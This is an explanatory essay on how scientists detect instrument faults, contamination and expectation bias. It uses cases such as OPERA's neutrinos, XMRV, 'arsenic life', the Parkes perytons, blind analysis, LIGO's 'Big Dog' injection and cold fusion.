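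Franklin replies that physicists can test a detector without knowing the answer to the disputed question. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes calibration as central to this reply, since it validates how an instrument produces results independently of how anyone interprets them. Weber's critics could send electrical pulses of known strength into their detectors, which were large metal bars, and check whether the bars registered the pulses.

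Franklin also points to specific mistakes on Weber's side, including one that people can recognize whatever they believe about gravitational waves. Weber had reported signals that reached two distant detectors at the same moment, but the two groups were recording in different time zones, and the signals were really about four hours apart.

Collins answers that the electrical pulses need not have settled the matter, because one can dispute whether such a pulse acts on a bar as a gravitational wave would. Weber could have rejected the comparison and held out for longer. Collins also denies claiming that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

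The objection that a substitute signal may not behave like the real one is reasonable. The OPERA team worried themselves that an injected pulse might not behave like a proton, but they could settle the question because they had real protons to time. In the 1970s nobody had a gravitational wave of known strength to send through a detector, so Weber's critics had to argue that their substitute was close enough to a real wave.

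OPERA largely avoided the regress because its clock could be checked without knowing how fast neutrinos travel. The experiment timed cosmic-ray muons with the same master clock, and nobody disputed the muons' speed. Even a physicist who believed that neutrinos could travel faster than light would have had to accept, from the 306 muons, that the clock had been wrong since 2008.

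## How is contamination ruled out?

OPERA's fault was in the team's own clock, but an instrument can work correctly and still measure contamination, which comes from outside the thing under study. If a machine detects mouse DNA in a tube of human blood, the tube may well contain mouse DNA, but the researchers still have to find out whether it came from the patient.

*Sources of error in the retracted scientific literature* (Casadevall, Steen and Fang, 2014) examined the retraction notices of 423 biomedical articles that contained errors but no sign of misconduct. Science News' *12 reasons research goes wrong* attributes more than half of these retractions to laboratory mistakes, such as measuring a drug incorrectly, and contamination was among the most common of these mistakes. According to Retraction Watch's *Barriers to retraction may impede correction of the literature* (2014), contamination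 accounted for 27% of the retractions before 2000 and 11.5% of those after, which is between about 50 and 115 of the 423.

Casadevall and colleagues suggest that the share fell because laboratories got better at testing the purity of their samples and began buying ready-made kits instead of mixing their own chemicals. But they warn that a contaminated kit could spoil results in many laboratories at once. The survey probably misses many cases of contamination. Researchers have misidentified their cells in hundreds of instances since the 1960s, yet Casadevall and colleagues found few retractions for contaminated cell lines. Retractions for honest error depend on somebody admitting the error, which is much more common in some fields than in others.

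### How it gets in

| Source of contamination | Main check |
|---|---|
| Chemicals, kits, water or growth medium | A blank that goes through every step |
| A cell line that carries a virus or is not what its label says | A search for the contaminant's own signature |
| Neighbouring samples, or earlier work in the same laboratory | Coded samples, sent to several laboratories |
| Radio interference | Pointing the telescope elsewhere |

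A *blank* is a negative control that contains everything except the material under study, such as pure water in place of blood. It has to go through every step the real samples do, because the contaminant could enter at any of them.

Biologists need blanks because some of their methods are extremely sensitive. The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, copies a chosen stretch of DNA in repeated cycles. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. PCR can therefore detect a rare virus in a drop of blood, but it can also detect a trace of stray DNA that fell into the tube.

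Coding the samples hides which came from patients and which from healthy people. Contamination in a kit should affect both groups about equally, but if a team handles its patients' samples more often, or on different days, the contaminant can turn up mostly in the patients. Mixing the samples under code numbers prevents this, and sending them to several laboratories shows whether the signal comes from the samples or from one laboratory. Searching for a signature works because a contaminant rarely gets into a sample without other material from the same source. Mouse DNA from a stray cell, for example, includes the rest of the mouse's genes.

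### XMRV and chronic fatigue syndrome

In 2006 researchers reported traces of an unknown virus in tissue from prostate tumours. They named it xenotropic murine leukaemia virus-related virus (XMRV) because it resembled viruses that cause leukaemia in mice. Three years later, Judy Mikovits's group at the Whittemore Peterson Institute reported in *Science* finding XMRV in patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, a disabling illness of unknown cause. Erlwein, Kaye and colleagues (2010), in *Failure to Detect the Novel Retrovirus XMRV in Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, give the figure as 68 of 101 patients, or 67%. The rate among healthy people was 3.7%.

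*Origin of XMRV and its Demise as a Human Pathogen* (Hohn and Bannert, 2011) lists apparently strong evidence for XMRV infection in humans: PCR results, antibodies against the virus, and live virus that could infect other cells. Agreement between different methods protects well against a fault in any one of them, but much less well against contamination. If there is real virus in the tube, PCR and cell culture will both detect it, however it got there.

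Erlwein and colleagues had reported by January 2010 that they could not find XMRV in British patients. Others could not find it either, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which worked with two other laboratories to test 51 patients and 56 healthy people. All three laboratories worked blind. Mikovits's group replied that the other laboratories had used inadequate tests or chosen the wrong patients. As in the dispute over Joe Weber's gravitational waves, each side could blame the other's methods.

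A mouse cell contains about 50 copies of DNA from leukaemia viruses, so less than one cell's worth of contamination can produce a positive PCR result. One way to detect this contamination was to test the same samples for other mouse DNA. *The xenotropic murine leukemia virus-related retrovirus debate continues at first international workshop* describes how Brigitte Huber's group at Tufts University did this. Every sample that tested positive for XMRV or a related virus also tested positive for two other kinds of mouse DNA, which a viral infection would not explain.

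Paprotka and colleagues then found out where the virus came from. Hohn and Bannert explain that a widely used line of prostate cancer cells, 22Rv1, contains more than ten copies of XMRV per cell. When researchers discovered this in 2009, it seemed to support the link with prostate cancer. But the line came from a human tumour that scientists had kept alive between 1992 and 1999 by transplanting it from mouse to mouse. Paprotka and colleagues tested stored samples from different stages of this process and found XMRV only in the late ones, so the patient had not had it.

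The mice did carry two other viruses, each matching part of XMRV. XMRV apparently arose in a mouse in the mid-1990s, when viral copying switched between these two templates six times and produced a patchwork. Paprotka and colleagues put the probability of the same patchwork forming independently again at 1.3 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 770 billion. Every published XMRV sequence, including those from patients, had the same six joins, so all must have descended from this one event.

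In principle, XMRV could still have escaped from a laboratory and infected people. But a retrovirus changes as it spreads, and the sequences from different patients were nearly identical. Human blood serum also inactivates the virus.

Knox and colleagues addressed the complaint about choosing the wrong patients by testing people whom the original institute, or an associated commercial laboratory called VIPDx, had already found positive. For 19 patients, they had duplicate samples drawn by the same person on the same day. VIPDx found XMRV in 10 of the 19, and Knox and colleagues found it in none. Because the patients and the day were the same, the difference had to come from the laboratories.

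That left the possibility that Knox's tests were not sensitive enough. *Multi-laboratory evaluations of XMRV nucleic acid detection assays* describes how a working group set up to protect the blood supply first addressed this by sending six laboratories coded samples with the virus added, as a positive control. All six had tests sensitive enough to detect it. The group then sent nine laboratories coded blood from 15 people who had previously tested positive and 15 healthy donors. Science News' *XMRV tie to chronic fatigue debunked* notes that the nine included the two laboratories that had first reported a link.

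The Massachusetts CFIDS/ME & FM Association's *XMRV not found in blood working group study* reports the results, released on 22 September 2011. Seven laboratories found no sign of the virus in any sample. The other two found signs of it, but they disagreed about which samples had it, and it turned up about as often in healthy donors as in patients. The original study had found the virus in 67% of patients and 3.7% of healthy people, but that difference disappeared when the laboratories tested samples without knowing whose blood they were.

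In May, *Science* had published an "expression of concern" about the 2009 paper. On the day of the nine-laboratory result, one of the groups behind the paper withdrew its part, having retested DNA from 15 of the patients and found an XMRV gene in six. The Japanese Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *XMRVに関する文献報告（続報）* (2011), a summary of the new papers, adds that the positive samples also contained two pieces of DNA from VP62, a plasmid (a ring of DNA that laboratories use to store and copy genes). A natural infection would not have left these pieces in a patient's blood. *Science* later retracted the whole paper.

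The 2006 prostate report stood for a year longer, until the journal retracted it in September 2012. *In-Depth Investigation of Archival and Prospectively Collected Samples* describes new tests of the original material. The stored RNA still tested positive for XMRV, but the prostate tissue did not, even the piece that had yielded the first XMRV sequence. The RNA also contained traces of an infected laboratory cell line.

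Hohn and Bannert report that many patients started taking antiretroviral drugs, which doctors prescribe for HIV, despite warnings that the link was unconfirmed. According to Bionity's *Chronic fatigue syndrome is not linked to suspect viruses*, some doctors were still prescribing the drugs when the US National Institutes of Health commissioned another blinded study to settle the question. That study also found no connection. Patients were advised not to give blood, and the investigator who presented the nine-laboratory result confirmed that this advice still stood.

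### The bacterium that seemed to use arsenic

The contaminant in the XMRV case was a virus that nobody knew was in the laboratory, whereas in the "arsenic life" case the researchers had added one of the two contaminants themselves.

In December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus. Every known organism needs phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. The bacterium, GFAJ-1, grew in a medium with no added phosphate, the form of phosphorus that cells use, but only if the team supplied plenty of arsenate, the equivalent arsenic compound. The team also found arsenic in gel slices containing the bacterium's DNA, and estimated that arsenic had replaced about 4% of the DNA's phosphorus.

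Both parts of the evidence depended on the purity of the materials. The medium with no added phosphate still contained 3 to 4 micromoles of phosphate per litre as an impurity, which may be enough for modest growth. The DNA came from cells that had been in a strong arsenate solution, so arsenic could have stuck to it without being part of it.

Reaves, Sinha and colleagues (2012), in *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells*, obtained the bacterium from the original team and tested both points. At the original phosphate level, GFAJ-1 grew just as densely without arsenate as with it. They then purified its DNA and at first found about as much arsenate as Wolfe-Simon's team had, but three washes with distilled water removed most of it. Chemically bound arsenate would not have washed off so easily.

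Next, Reaves and colleagues spun the DNA in a dense salt solution to separate it from other substances, and measured the arsenate in each layer. The layer with the most DNA gave a reading of 373, compared with 329 for a blank of pure water. If arsenic had replaced 4% of the phosphorus, the reading should have been about 122,000. The method could rule out replacement above roughly 0.1%. Separately, they left the DNA in a refrigerator for two months. Bonds between arsenate and its neighbours should break quickly in water, but the long strands were still intact.

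Reaves and colleagues could not confirm why GFAJ-1 had seemed to need arsenate. When they used the original recipe, they could not get the cells to grow, even with ample phosphate, until they added a nutrient such as the amino acid glutamate. They suggest that an impurity in the first team's arsenate had the same effect, but they did not have that batch to test. The DNA result is more secure because they reproduced the original signal and then removed it by washing.

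Wolfe-Simon replied that the cells might still use arsenate, but too little and in too unstable a form to detect easily, according to Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*. Reaves and colleagues agree that traces might get into some small molecules, but they point out that so little could not replace phosphorus, as the original claim required.

*Science* left the "arsenic life" paper in place for another thirteen years before retracting it in July 2025. In 2014, Casadevall and colleagues used it as an example of an erroneous article that had not been retracted. Why Evolution Is True's *Science finally retracts the 2010 “arsenic life” paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon* (2025) reproduces the retraction notice, in which the editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, explains that in 2012 the journal's editors reserved retraction for data manipulation or problems that authors reported themselves.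 He says they would now also retract a paper if its experiments did not support its main conclusions. Thorp stressed that nobody suspected fraud.

All the surviving authors objected to the retraction. Ten of them wrote in a joint letter that they stood by their data, and that arguments over how well data support a conclusion are a normal part of science and no reason to retract. One of the ten, Ariel Anbar, complained in Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) that the editors had blamed contamination in a blog post but not in the retraction notice, and that the authors had not seen the post beforehand. Anbar says that they had answered the contamination argument in 2011, and that the 2012 tests did not faithfully reproduce their conditions.

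Both sides cite the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which let editors retract unreliable findings after a major honest error. The authors do not dispute this, but they object in their letter that the journal alleged neither misconduct nor error. The editors did allege an error in the blog post, where they called the data flawed because of contamination. But Anbar has a point about the notice, in which the editors wrote that the experiments do not support the conclusion but did not explain why, although they had a clear explanation. People outside the team also disagreed. The biologist who writes Why Evolution Is True thinks the claim was wrong but would have attached a warning to the paper instead of retracting it. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared in print, wants journals to retract clearly incorrect papers more often, because they waste other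 scientists' time.

### Microwave ovens at Parkes

Radio astronomers can check for contamination by tracing a signal to its source. In the 2000s and early 2010s, the Parkes telescope in Australia kept picking up brief bursts that astronomers called perytons. Each swept from high to low frequency, much like a pulse from deep space, which does so because thin gas between the stars delays low frequencies more. In 2007, astronomers reported the first fast radio burst, a flash that seemed to come from far outside the galaxy. Its sweep was very similar to that of the perytons, so if they were interference, it might be too.

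Several clues suggested that perytons were local, but did not identify their source. Perytons showed up simultaneously in all 13 beams of the telescope's receiver, which point at slightly different patches of sky. The 25 in the literature had also all arrived during office hours.

*Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) describes how a new interference monitor helped by covering a much wider range of frequencies than the telescope's receiver. In January 2015 the telescope detected three perytons at about 1.4 gigahertz, and each time the monitor recorded a strong signal at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz. A similar monitor 400 kilometres away picked up such a signal only once, probably by coincidence. Microwave ovens operate in this range, and the site had several.

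The first tests were disappointing. On 27 February the team heated mugs of water in three ovens and recorded one peryton, during the test of the oven in the telescope tower. But the tower is shielded, and somebody had been using the staff kitchen's oven at the time. On 12 March the team pointed the telescope in directions where perytons were common, ran the ovens again and found nothing.

On 17 March the researchers stopped the microwave ovens by opening the door instead of waiting for the timer. The staff kitchen's oven produced three perytons, each at the exact moment the door opened, with the same sweep as most of the earlier ones. An oven in the visitors' centre accounted for a second group with a smaller sweep. Opening the door produced a peryton about half the time, and only when the dish did not block the path from the oven to the receiver. Apparently the part that generates the microwaves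 gives off a short burst as it shuts down, which escapes if the door is open.

Petroff and colleagues could not fully explain 16 perytons that the telescope recorded within seven minutes in 1998. Many were 22 seconds apart, which matches the cycle of the kitchen oven on reduced power. But nobody was opening the oven door that regularly, and the team could not reproduce the effect with the door shut. They guess that a piece of foil had been caught in the door.

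Knowing the source of the contamination also helped to rule it out as the cause of the fast radio burst. The burst had arrived at 5:50 in the morning, when the visitors' centre was closed and the dish was blocking the path from the kitchen. It was also bright in only three beams. Petroff and colleagues concluded that the burst was probably real, even though the contaminant closely imitated it.

### BLC1, the signal from Proxima Centauri

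A later case at the Parkes telescope was harder to resolve. Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for signals from other civilisations, was using the telescope to observe Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. On 29 April 2019 it recorded a narrow radio signal near 982 megahertz, which it named BLC1, for Breakthrough Listen candidate 1. No known natural source produces such a narrow signal. The signal's frequency also drifted slowly, as it would if the transmitter were on a moving planet.

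The main check was to alternate between 30-minute observations of Proxima Centauri and 5-minute observations of other objects. A transmitter near the telescope should show up in both. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that BLC1 appeared in five of the observations of the star over five hours and in none of the first eight observations of other objects. The ninth contained something faint near the same frequency, but it was not drifting, so the team called it inconclusive.

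The shorter observations were about three times less sensitive, but BLC1 averaged 18 times the noise, so it should still have reached about six times the noise in them. Australian regulators had no transmitter registered at the frequency. The drift did not match any car, aircraft, satellite or space probe that the team considered. The team observed the star again in November 2020 and in April and May 2021 and did not find the signal.

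Sheikh and colleagues searched the rest of the data for signals at other frequencies that had drifted in proportion to BLC1 at the same time. They found 36 whose shape over the following hours was very similar to BLC1's, and another 27 that were mirror images of it. All 63 appeared when the telescope was pointing away from the star, so they were interference. Three were separated from BLC1 by multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, a frequency typical of the clocks in ordinary digital electronics.

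This pattern suggests *intermodulation*, in which two signals mix in a circuit and produce new ones at sums and differences of their frequencies. BLC1 was one of these new signals, and its strength happened to rise and fall with the observing schedule. The team never identified the device responsible, but they did not need to do so to determine whether the signal came from Earth.

### What a clean blank can show

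The eight clean observations were, in effect, eight blanks, but BLC1 was still interference. A clean blank shows only that no detectable amount of the contaminant got in during the steps the blank went through, at the time it went through them.

A blank cannot reveal contamination that happened before it was introduced. The stored prostate RNA already contained the virus XMRV, so a tube of water tested alongside it years later could have tested negative. Researchers had to go back to the tissue to find the contamination. A blank also needs to be run alongside a positive control, because a test that cannot detect the virus will always give a negative result.

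Intermittent contamination is harder to rule out. If it gets into one tube in twenty at random, a single blank will miss it 95% of the time, and it takes 59 clean blanks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Interference that was present half the time, at random, would be absent from eight observations in a row about once in 256 tries. But the software that found BLC1 had searched billions of frequency channels for signals that appeared only when the telescope was pointing at the star, and Sheikh and colleagues think it may have selected from hundreds of these interference by-products. With that many, it is not very surprising that one was absent from every blank by chance.

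More blanks of the same kind would help only if the interference was random. Sheikh and colleagues recommend observing with two distant telescopes simultaneously where possible. Parkes and South Africa's MeerKAT can both observe Proxima Centauri for about four and a half hours at a time, and a faulty clock near one telescope should not produce the same signal at the other, regardless of when the interference occurs.

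## Can the checking itself bias the result?

Researchers usually begin the checks described so far when a result surprises them, and they rarely examine expected results as closely. They therefore tend to miss errors that produce the answer they expected. This uneven scrutiny can bias a result even if every individual check is sound.

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 analyses of a quantity whose true value is 50. Twenty of them contain a bug. Ten bugs raise the answer by 5 and ten lower it by 5, so they cancel and the average is 50. But the researchers expect a low value, and they debug only the answers that come out high. They fix the ten upward bugs and leave the ten downward ones, and the average becomes

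$$\frac{90 \times 50 + 10 \times 45}{100} = 49.5$$

Selective debugging has halved the number of bugs in the laboratory's analyses but made the average less accurate, because the remaining errors no longer cancel out. Running 10,000 analyses would not remove this systematic error, because the same share of them would still contain a downward bug. If the researchers had debugged a random half of the analyses instead, they would have fixed about five bugs of each kind, and the average would have stayed close to 50.

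### Signs of it in the history of physics

Jeng describes a likely example in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. Nichols and Hull made one of the first measurements of the pressure of light and reported that it agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Other physicists later found that the pair had used the wrong kind of logarithm in places and made several mistakes with units. The corrected result differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked their arithmetic more carefully if the mistakes had worsened the agreement instead of improving it.

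In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a ratio between the magnetism and the rotation of electrons. Their theory predicted 1, and they got 1.02, with an uncertainty of 0.10. The correct value is about 2. The physicist Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated the work and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison speculates that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults that raised their answer and left the ones that lowered it, as the laboratory in the example did.

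Checking can also bias a result when a team looks for mistakes only until the answer agrees with the accepted value, and then publishes. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this *stopping bias* and think it is probably the most common kind of bias in their field. They suspect it in four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s, which came out about 17 kilometres per second too low.

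Klein and Roodman also compared about 80 older measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, with the average physicists accepted at the time and with the modern value. They measured the total disagreement using chi-squared, which should have been about 83 if the stated uncertainties were right. It was 131 around the old averages and 250 around the modern values, so the measurements agreed better with what physicists already believed. This does not prove bias, because Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities themselves, and teams that used similar techniques may have shared the same undiscovered faults.

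### Millikan and the charge of the electron

Richard Feynman told a well-known story about uneven scrutiny in *Cargo Cult Science* (1974). Robert Millikan had measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops move through air, and his value was slightly too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later measurement was a little higher than the last, until the values settled at the right level. Physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason to reject it, he said, while those who got a number close to Millikan's "didn't look so hard".

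The published numbers don't fit this very well. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the values its author could trace. Millikan's 1917 figure was 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, about 0.6% below the modern 1.602. A 1928 measurement gave almost the same value as Millikan's, one in 1929 gave 1.599, and by 1931 another gave 1.603, slightly above the modern figure. Two measurements from 1936 gave 1.607 and 1.585. Apart from a review article, SciPython finds only two results from other methods that seem tied to Millikan's value, and the uncertainty range of one includes the modern value.

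The change came mostly from a new method. NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* explains that physicists in the 1930s used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in crystals, and from this worked out how many atoms a given mass contains. They then calculated the electron's charge from the electricity needed to deposit a known mass of metal. The result openly contradicted Millikan's. DavePhD, a contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, rejects Feynman's account and quotes a 1935 review that describes two rival values more than 7 parts in 1,000 apart. Physicists traced most of the difference to the viscosity figure, which came almost entirely from a measurement by one of Millikan's students.

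So Feynman was right about the viscosity but probably wrong about the slow drift. His claim about what physicists did in private is harder to test, because the published values don't include the ones they threw away. Jeng notes that Millikan claimed to have reported every drop from 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks show that he left some out, a few of them only because their charge was too far from the value he believed in.

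### How blind analysis works

Blind analysis prevents uneven scrutiny by fixing the method before anyone can see what answer it gives. Frank Dunnington did this in 1932 when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation depended on an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington asked his machinist to make that angle close to 340 degrees but not exactly 340, so he could not calculate the ratio until he learned the true angle.

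Modern teams usually hide the answer in software by adding an offset. KTeV, an experiment that measured a tiny difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter, used this formula:

$$\text{displayed value} = \pm 1 \times \text{true value} + C$$

The computer chose the sign and the constant C at random and hid both from the physicists. Both stayed the same from one run to the next, so the physicists could see how much a correction changed the answer, but not whether it brought the answer closer to what they expected. The team wanted to measure the quantity to within 1 or 2 units and expected a value between a few units and about 15. C was typically tens of units, so they could learn nothing useful from the displayed value. They had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating their systematic errors, but they removed C only a week before announcing the result.

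A hidden offset changed the outcome of a search for free quarks, particles whose charge is a third or two thirds of an electron's. William Fairbank's group measured the charge on small metal spheres and got −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 electron charges, very close to −1/3, 0 and +1/3. After other physicists suggested that expectations might have influenced the complicated calculations, the group recalculated the charges with a random offset hidden in the data. This time it got +0.189 and +0.253, which fit no major theory.

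Physicists looking for a rare event more often use a *closed signal region*. They work out from simulations where in the data the event would appear and hide a slightly larger region around it. They then use only the data outside that region to choose their cuts, the rules for which events to keep, and to estimate how many ordinary events, or background, should be inside. When their colleagues have approved the method, they open the region and count the events. A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory pioneered this around 1990 while searching for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon. The team found no events in the region, so it published an upper limit on how often the decay could happen.

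The region has to stay hidden because small biases add up. Klein and Roodman imagine 2,500 background events and ten cuts that should each keep 90% of them, leaving about 872. If the physicists can see the region while they adjust the cuts, they may favour settings that keep slightly more events there. A bias of 1% per cut would leave about 963. The excess of 91 is about three times the expected random scatter of 30, so the team would have a three-sigma signal made entirely of background. Klein and Roodman admit that a 1% bias in every cut would take some effort or bad luck.

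In fields that compare groups, a data manager can randomly reassign labels such as "drug" and "placebo", so that any difference the analyst sees is due to chance. The analyst decides how to handle outliers and missing values with these shuffled labels, then runs the finished analysis on the correct ones. *Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on blinding in psychology, notes that this needs at least two people, one to hide the outcome and one to plan the analysis. For images judged by eye, *avoiding bias by blinding* (2020), a post about microscopy, recommends the simpler method of scrambling the file names so that nobody knows which sample a picture shows.

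Researchers can also mix fake signals into the data. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada estimated the number of neutrinos coming from the Sun by counting the neutrons they knocked loose in a tank of heavy water. For its second measurement, the team added an unknown number of neutrons produced by cosmic rays and removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%, so that nobody could tell whether the count was getting close to the earlier result. After restoring the data, the team measured 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, compared with 5.09 million the first time. The difference was well within the uncertainties.

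### The case for blinding outside physics

In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* that biologists, psychologists and social scientists should adopt blind analysis too. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that particle physicists and cosmologists use it because they happened to notice the problem, not because their fields are especially prone to bias. Other researchers often confuse blind analysis with double-blind trials. In those trials, patients and doctors don't know who is getting the drug, but the analyst may still see the results while choosing how to analyse them.

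Even ordinary blinding is rare in some fields. Nautilus' *The best way to reduce research bias is hiding in plain view* describes a survey of 492 studies in ecology, evolution and animal behaviour. Just over 13% of the experiments susceptible to confirmation bias reported any blinding.

Medical researchers have objected that a blinded team might fail to notice that a treatment was harming patients. MacCoun proposes a separate monitoring team that can see the results. He and Perlmutter do not want to make blind analysis compulsory, and think researchers should test its benefits and drawbacks as they would those of any treatment. That seems sensible, because most of the evidence for blind analysis comes from physics, where the analyst can often separate the final number from the rest of the work.

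### LIGO's "Big Dog"

The fake signal that LIGO added in 2010 was a drill for the whole process of making a discovery. Nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave directly. In 2009 LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, agreed that a small team could secretly add signals to the detectors, or add none. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO physicists, recall in Nautilus that only about five people knew what the team did, and much of the top management did not. To imitate a wave, the team used a magnetic field to nudge one of the masses whose separation the detector measures. The nudge left traces in certain data channels, which everyone else had promised not to look at.

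On 16 September 2010 the software flagged a strong signal within about a minute. It had the rising "chirp" that physicists expected from two black holes or neutron stars spiralling together. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for half an hour and then alerted robotic telescopes. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they nicknamed it "Big Dog".

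Everyone knew the signal might be fake but treated it as real for six months. According to LIGO, it was strong in both American detectors, weaker in Virgo, and undetected by the less sensitive GEO detector in Germany. The analysts calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They found no plausible instrumental cause that could have affected sites thousands of kilometres apart at the same moment. Telescopes found no afterglow, although their images covered only part of the area where the source might have been. A separate detection committee reviewed all this work.

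Hundreds of members also argued over the title of the discovery paper. Some wanted to claim a detection, others wanted to claim only evidence, and others wanted to wait for a second event. They settled on a title that began "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves".

On 14 March 2011 about 300 members met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. They voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce, and approved the draft for submission to a journal. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened an envelope he had been carrying for six months and told them that the signal was a fake.

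The exercise tested the software, the search for faults, the estimates of the source's properties and the collaborations' ability to agree on what counted as enough evidence. It also exposed two bugs in the software that made the fake: an outdated model and a sign error in the signal sent to one detector. As a result, the analysts concluded that two black holes had merged, when the injection team had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Kanner and Weinstein think the possibility of a fake also kept people honest, because it gave both enthusiasts and sceptics a reason to doubt their first reaction. When a real signal arrived in 2015, the team reused the checklist from the drill.

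However, Big Dog was a positive control that tested whether the scientists would accept a good signal. They never had to reject a convincing artefact, because the injection team had tried to make the injected signal look real.

Fake signals can also mislead people later if nobody records them properly. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) searched old LIGO data with modern software and found what looked like a signal from two neutron stars merging, dated June 2007. Noise would produce a signal that strong less than once in a billion years. They had excluded every fake signal on the public lists and checked LIGO's internal records for others. But in the channel that controlled one of the detector's mirrors, they found an undocumented fake signal with matching time and properties.

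### What blinding misses, and what may change afterwards

Klein and Roodman stress that blind analysis prevents only bias from the experimenter's expectations. It cannot reveal a broken instrument or a mistaken assumption. OPERA's physicists hid their answer from themselves and still measured the wrong speed for neutrinos because their clock was faulty.

Blinding can also hide an obvious problem or discovery until late in the work. Klein and Roodman quote the physicist Burt Richter, whose group was looking for a rare pion decay. The group concentrated on reducing the background because an earlier experiment had suggested that the signal would be extremely faint. Then they heard that physicists at CERN had seen a signal about a hundred times larger than the earlier experiment's limit. Richter changed one setting, saw the signal, and realised that they could have seen it on the first day. Klein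 and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible, and letting the team explore a small sample of the data openly if a large signal is possible.

A team faces a harder choice when it opens the signal region and finds events that are plainly background, which a cut it forgot to apply would have removed. Adding the cut now means changing the method after seeing the result, which blinding was supposed to prevent. But Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result that the team knows is wrong just because the analysis was blind. The team can keep the events and accept a weaker result, or add the cut and work out how the late change affects the statistics.

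No single code covers these decisions, but the usual advice is fairly consistent:

- Before unblinding, agree on what to do about the problems that seem most likely, and let colleagues outside the analysis group help decide when the work is ready.
- In the paper, list every change that came after unblinding and explain the reason for it.
- Label later analyses "post-blind", which MacCoun says readers should treat as less credible.

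Publishing the original result alongside any revised one also helps. In 1985 physicists at the University of California, Irvine, tested Newton's law of gravity with a 43-gram weight whose mass they knew only to within 1%. Someone outside the group withheld the exact mass until the physicists had finished the analysis. They later improved the analysis and published both the new result and the one they had got when they first learned the mass.

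## Which results were announced too early, and how were they corrected?

LIGO's members rehearsed the decision to announce a discovery years before they had one. Most teams don't rehearse that decision, and some have announced results that turned out to be wrong. In each of the three cases below, the original team hadn't done a particular check, and the claim failed once someone did it.

| Claim | Missing check | Who made it | Time to correction |
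|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water (1989) | The same cell with ordinary water, and a sound measurement of radiation | Other laboratories | Six weeks for most physicists, eight months for an official panel |
| Gravitational waves from the birth of the universe (2014) | A measurement of dust in the same patch of sky | The original team and a rival one, together | About eleven months |
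| A superconductor that works at room temperature (2023) | The same tests on an impurity in the sample | Other laboratories | About a month for the likely cause, four months for a firm verdict |

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed at a University of Utah press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode, and they said the cell then gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

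Their paper did not come out until April, and it gave few details. The University of Utah wanted to establish priority because Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was working on something similar. The two groups had apparently agreed to send papers to *Nature* together on 24 March, but Utah held its press conference the day before.

The paper did not report the obvious negative control, an identical cell filled with ordinary water. Ordinary hydrogen fuses far less readily than deuterium, so if that cell had produced the same extra heat, fusion could not have been the cause.

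The radiation was also wrong. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release about 3.65 million electronvolts (MeV) on average, and about half of these fusions give off a neutron. One watt of heat would therefore need

$$\frac{1\ \text{J/s}}{3.65\ \text{MeV} \times 1.6\times10^{-13}\ \text{J/MeV}} \approx 1.7\times10^{12}$$

fusions per second, which would produce nearly a trillion neutrons per second. That would soon have killed anyone standing nearby. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 per second and suggested that most of the heat came from some unknown nuclear process. Even the 40,000 were doubtful. The evidence for them was a peak in the gamma rays around the cell, and physicists at MIT pointed out that it was narrower than the detector could have recorded.

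Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. A group at Georgia Tech announced that it had found neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector gave false readings when it got warm. Chemists at Caltech found no extra heat, and showed that an unstirred cell can be hotter in one place than another, so a single thermometer may give a misleading reading. Fleischmann and Pons replied that gas bubbles stirred the liquid well enough. But at a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered their claim dead.

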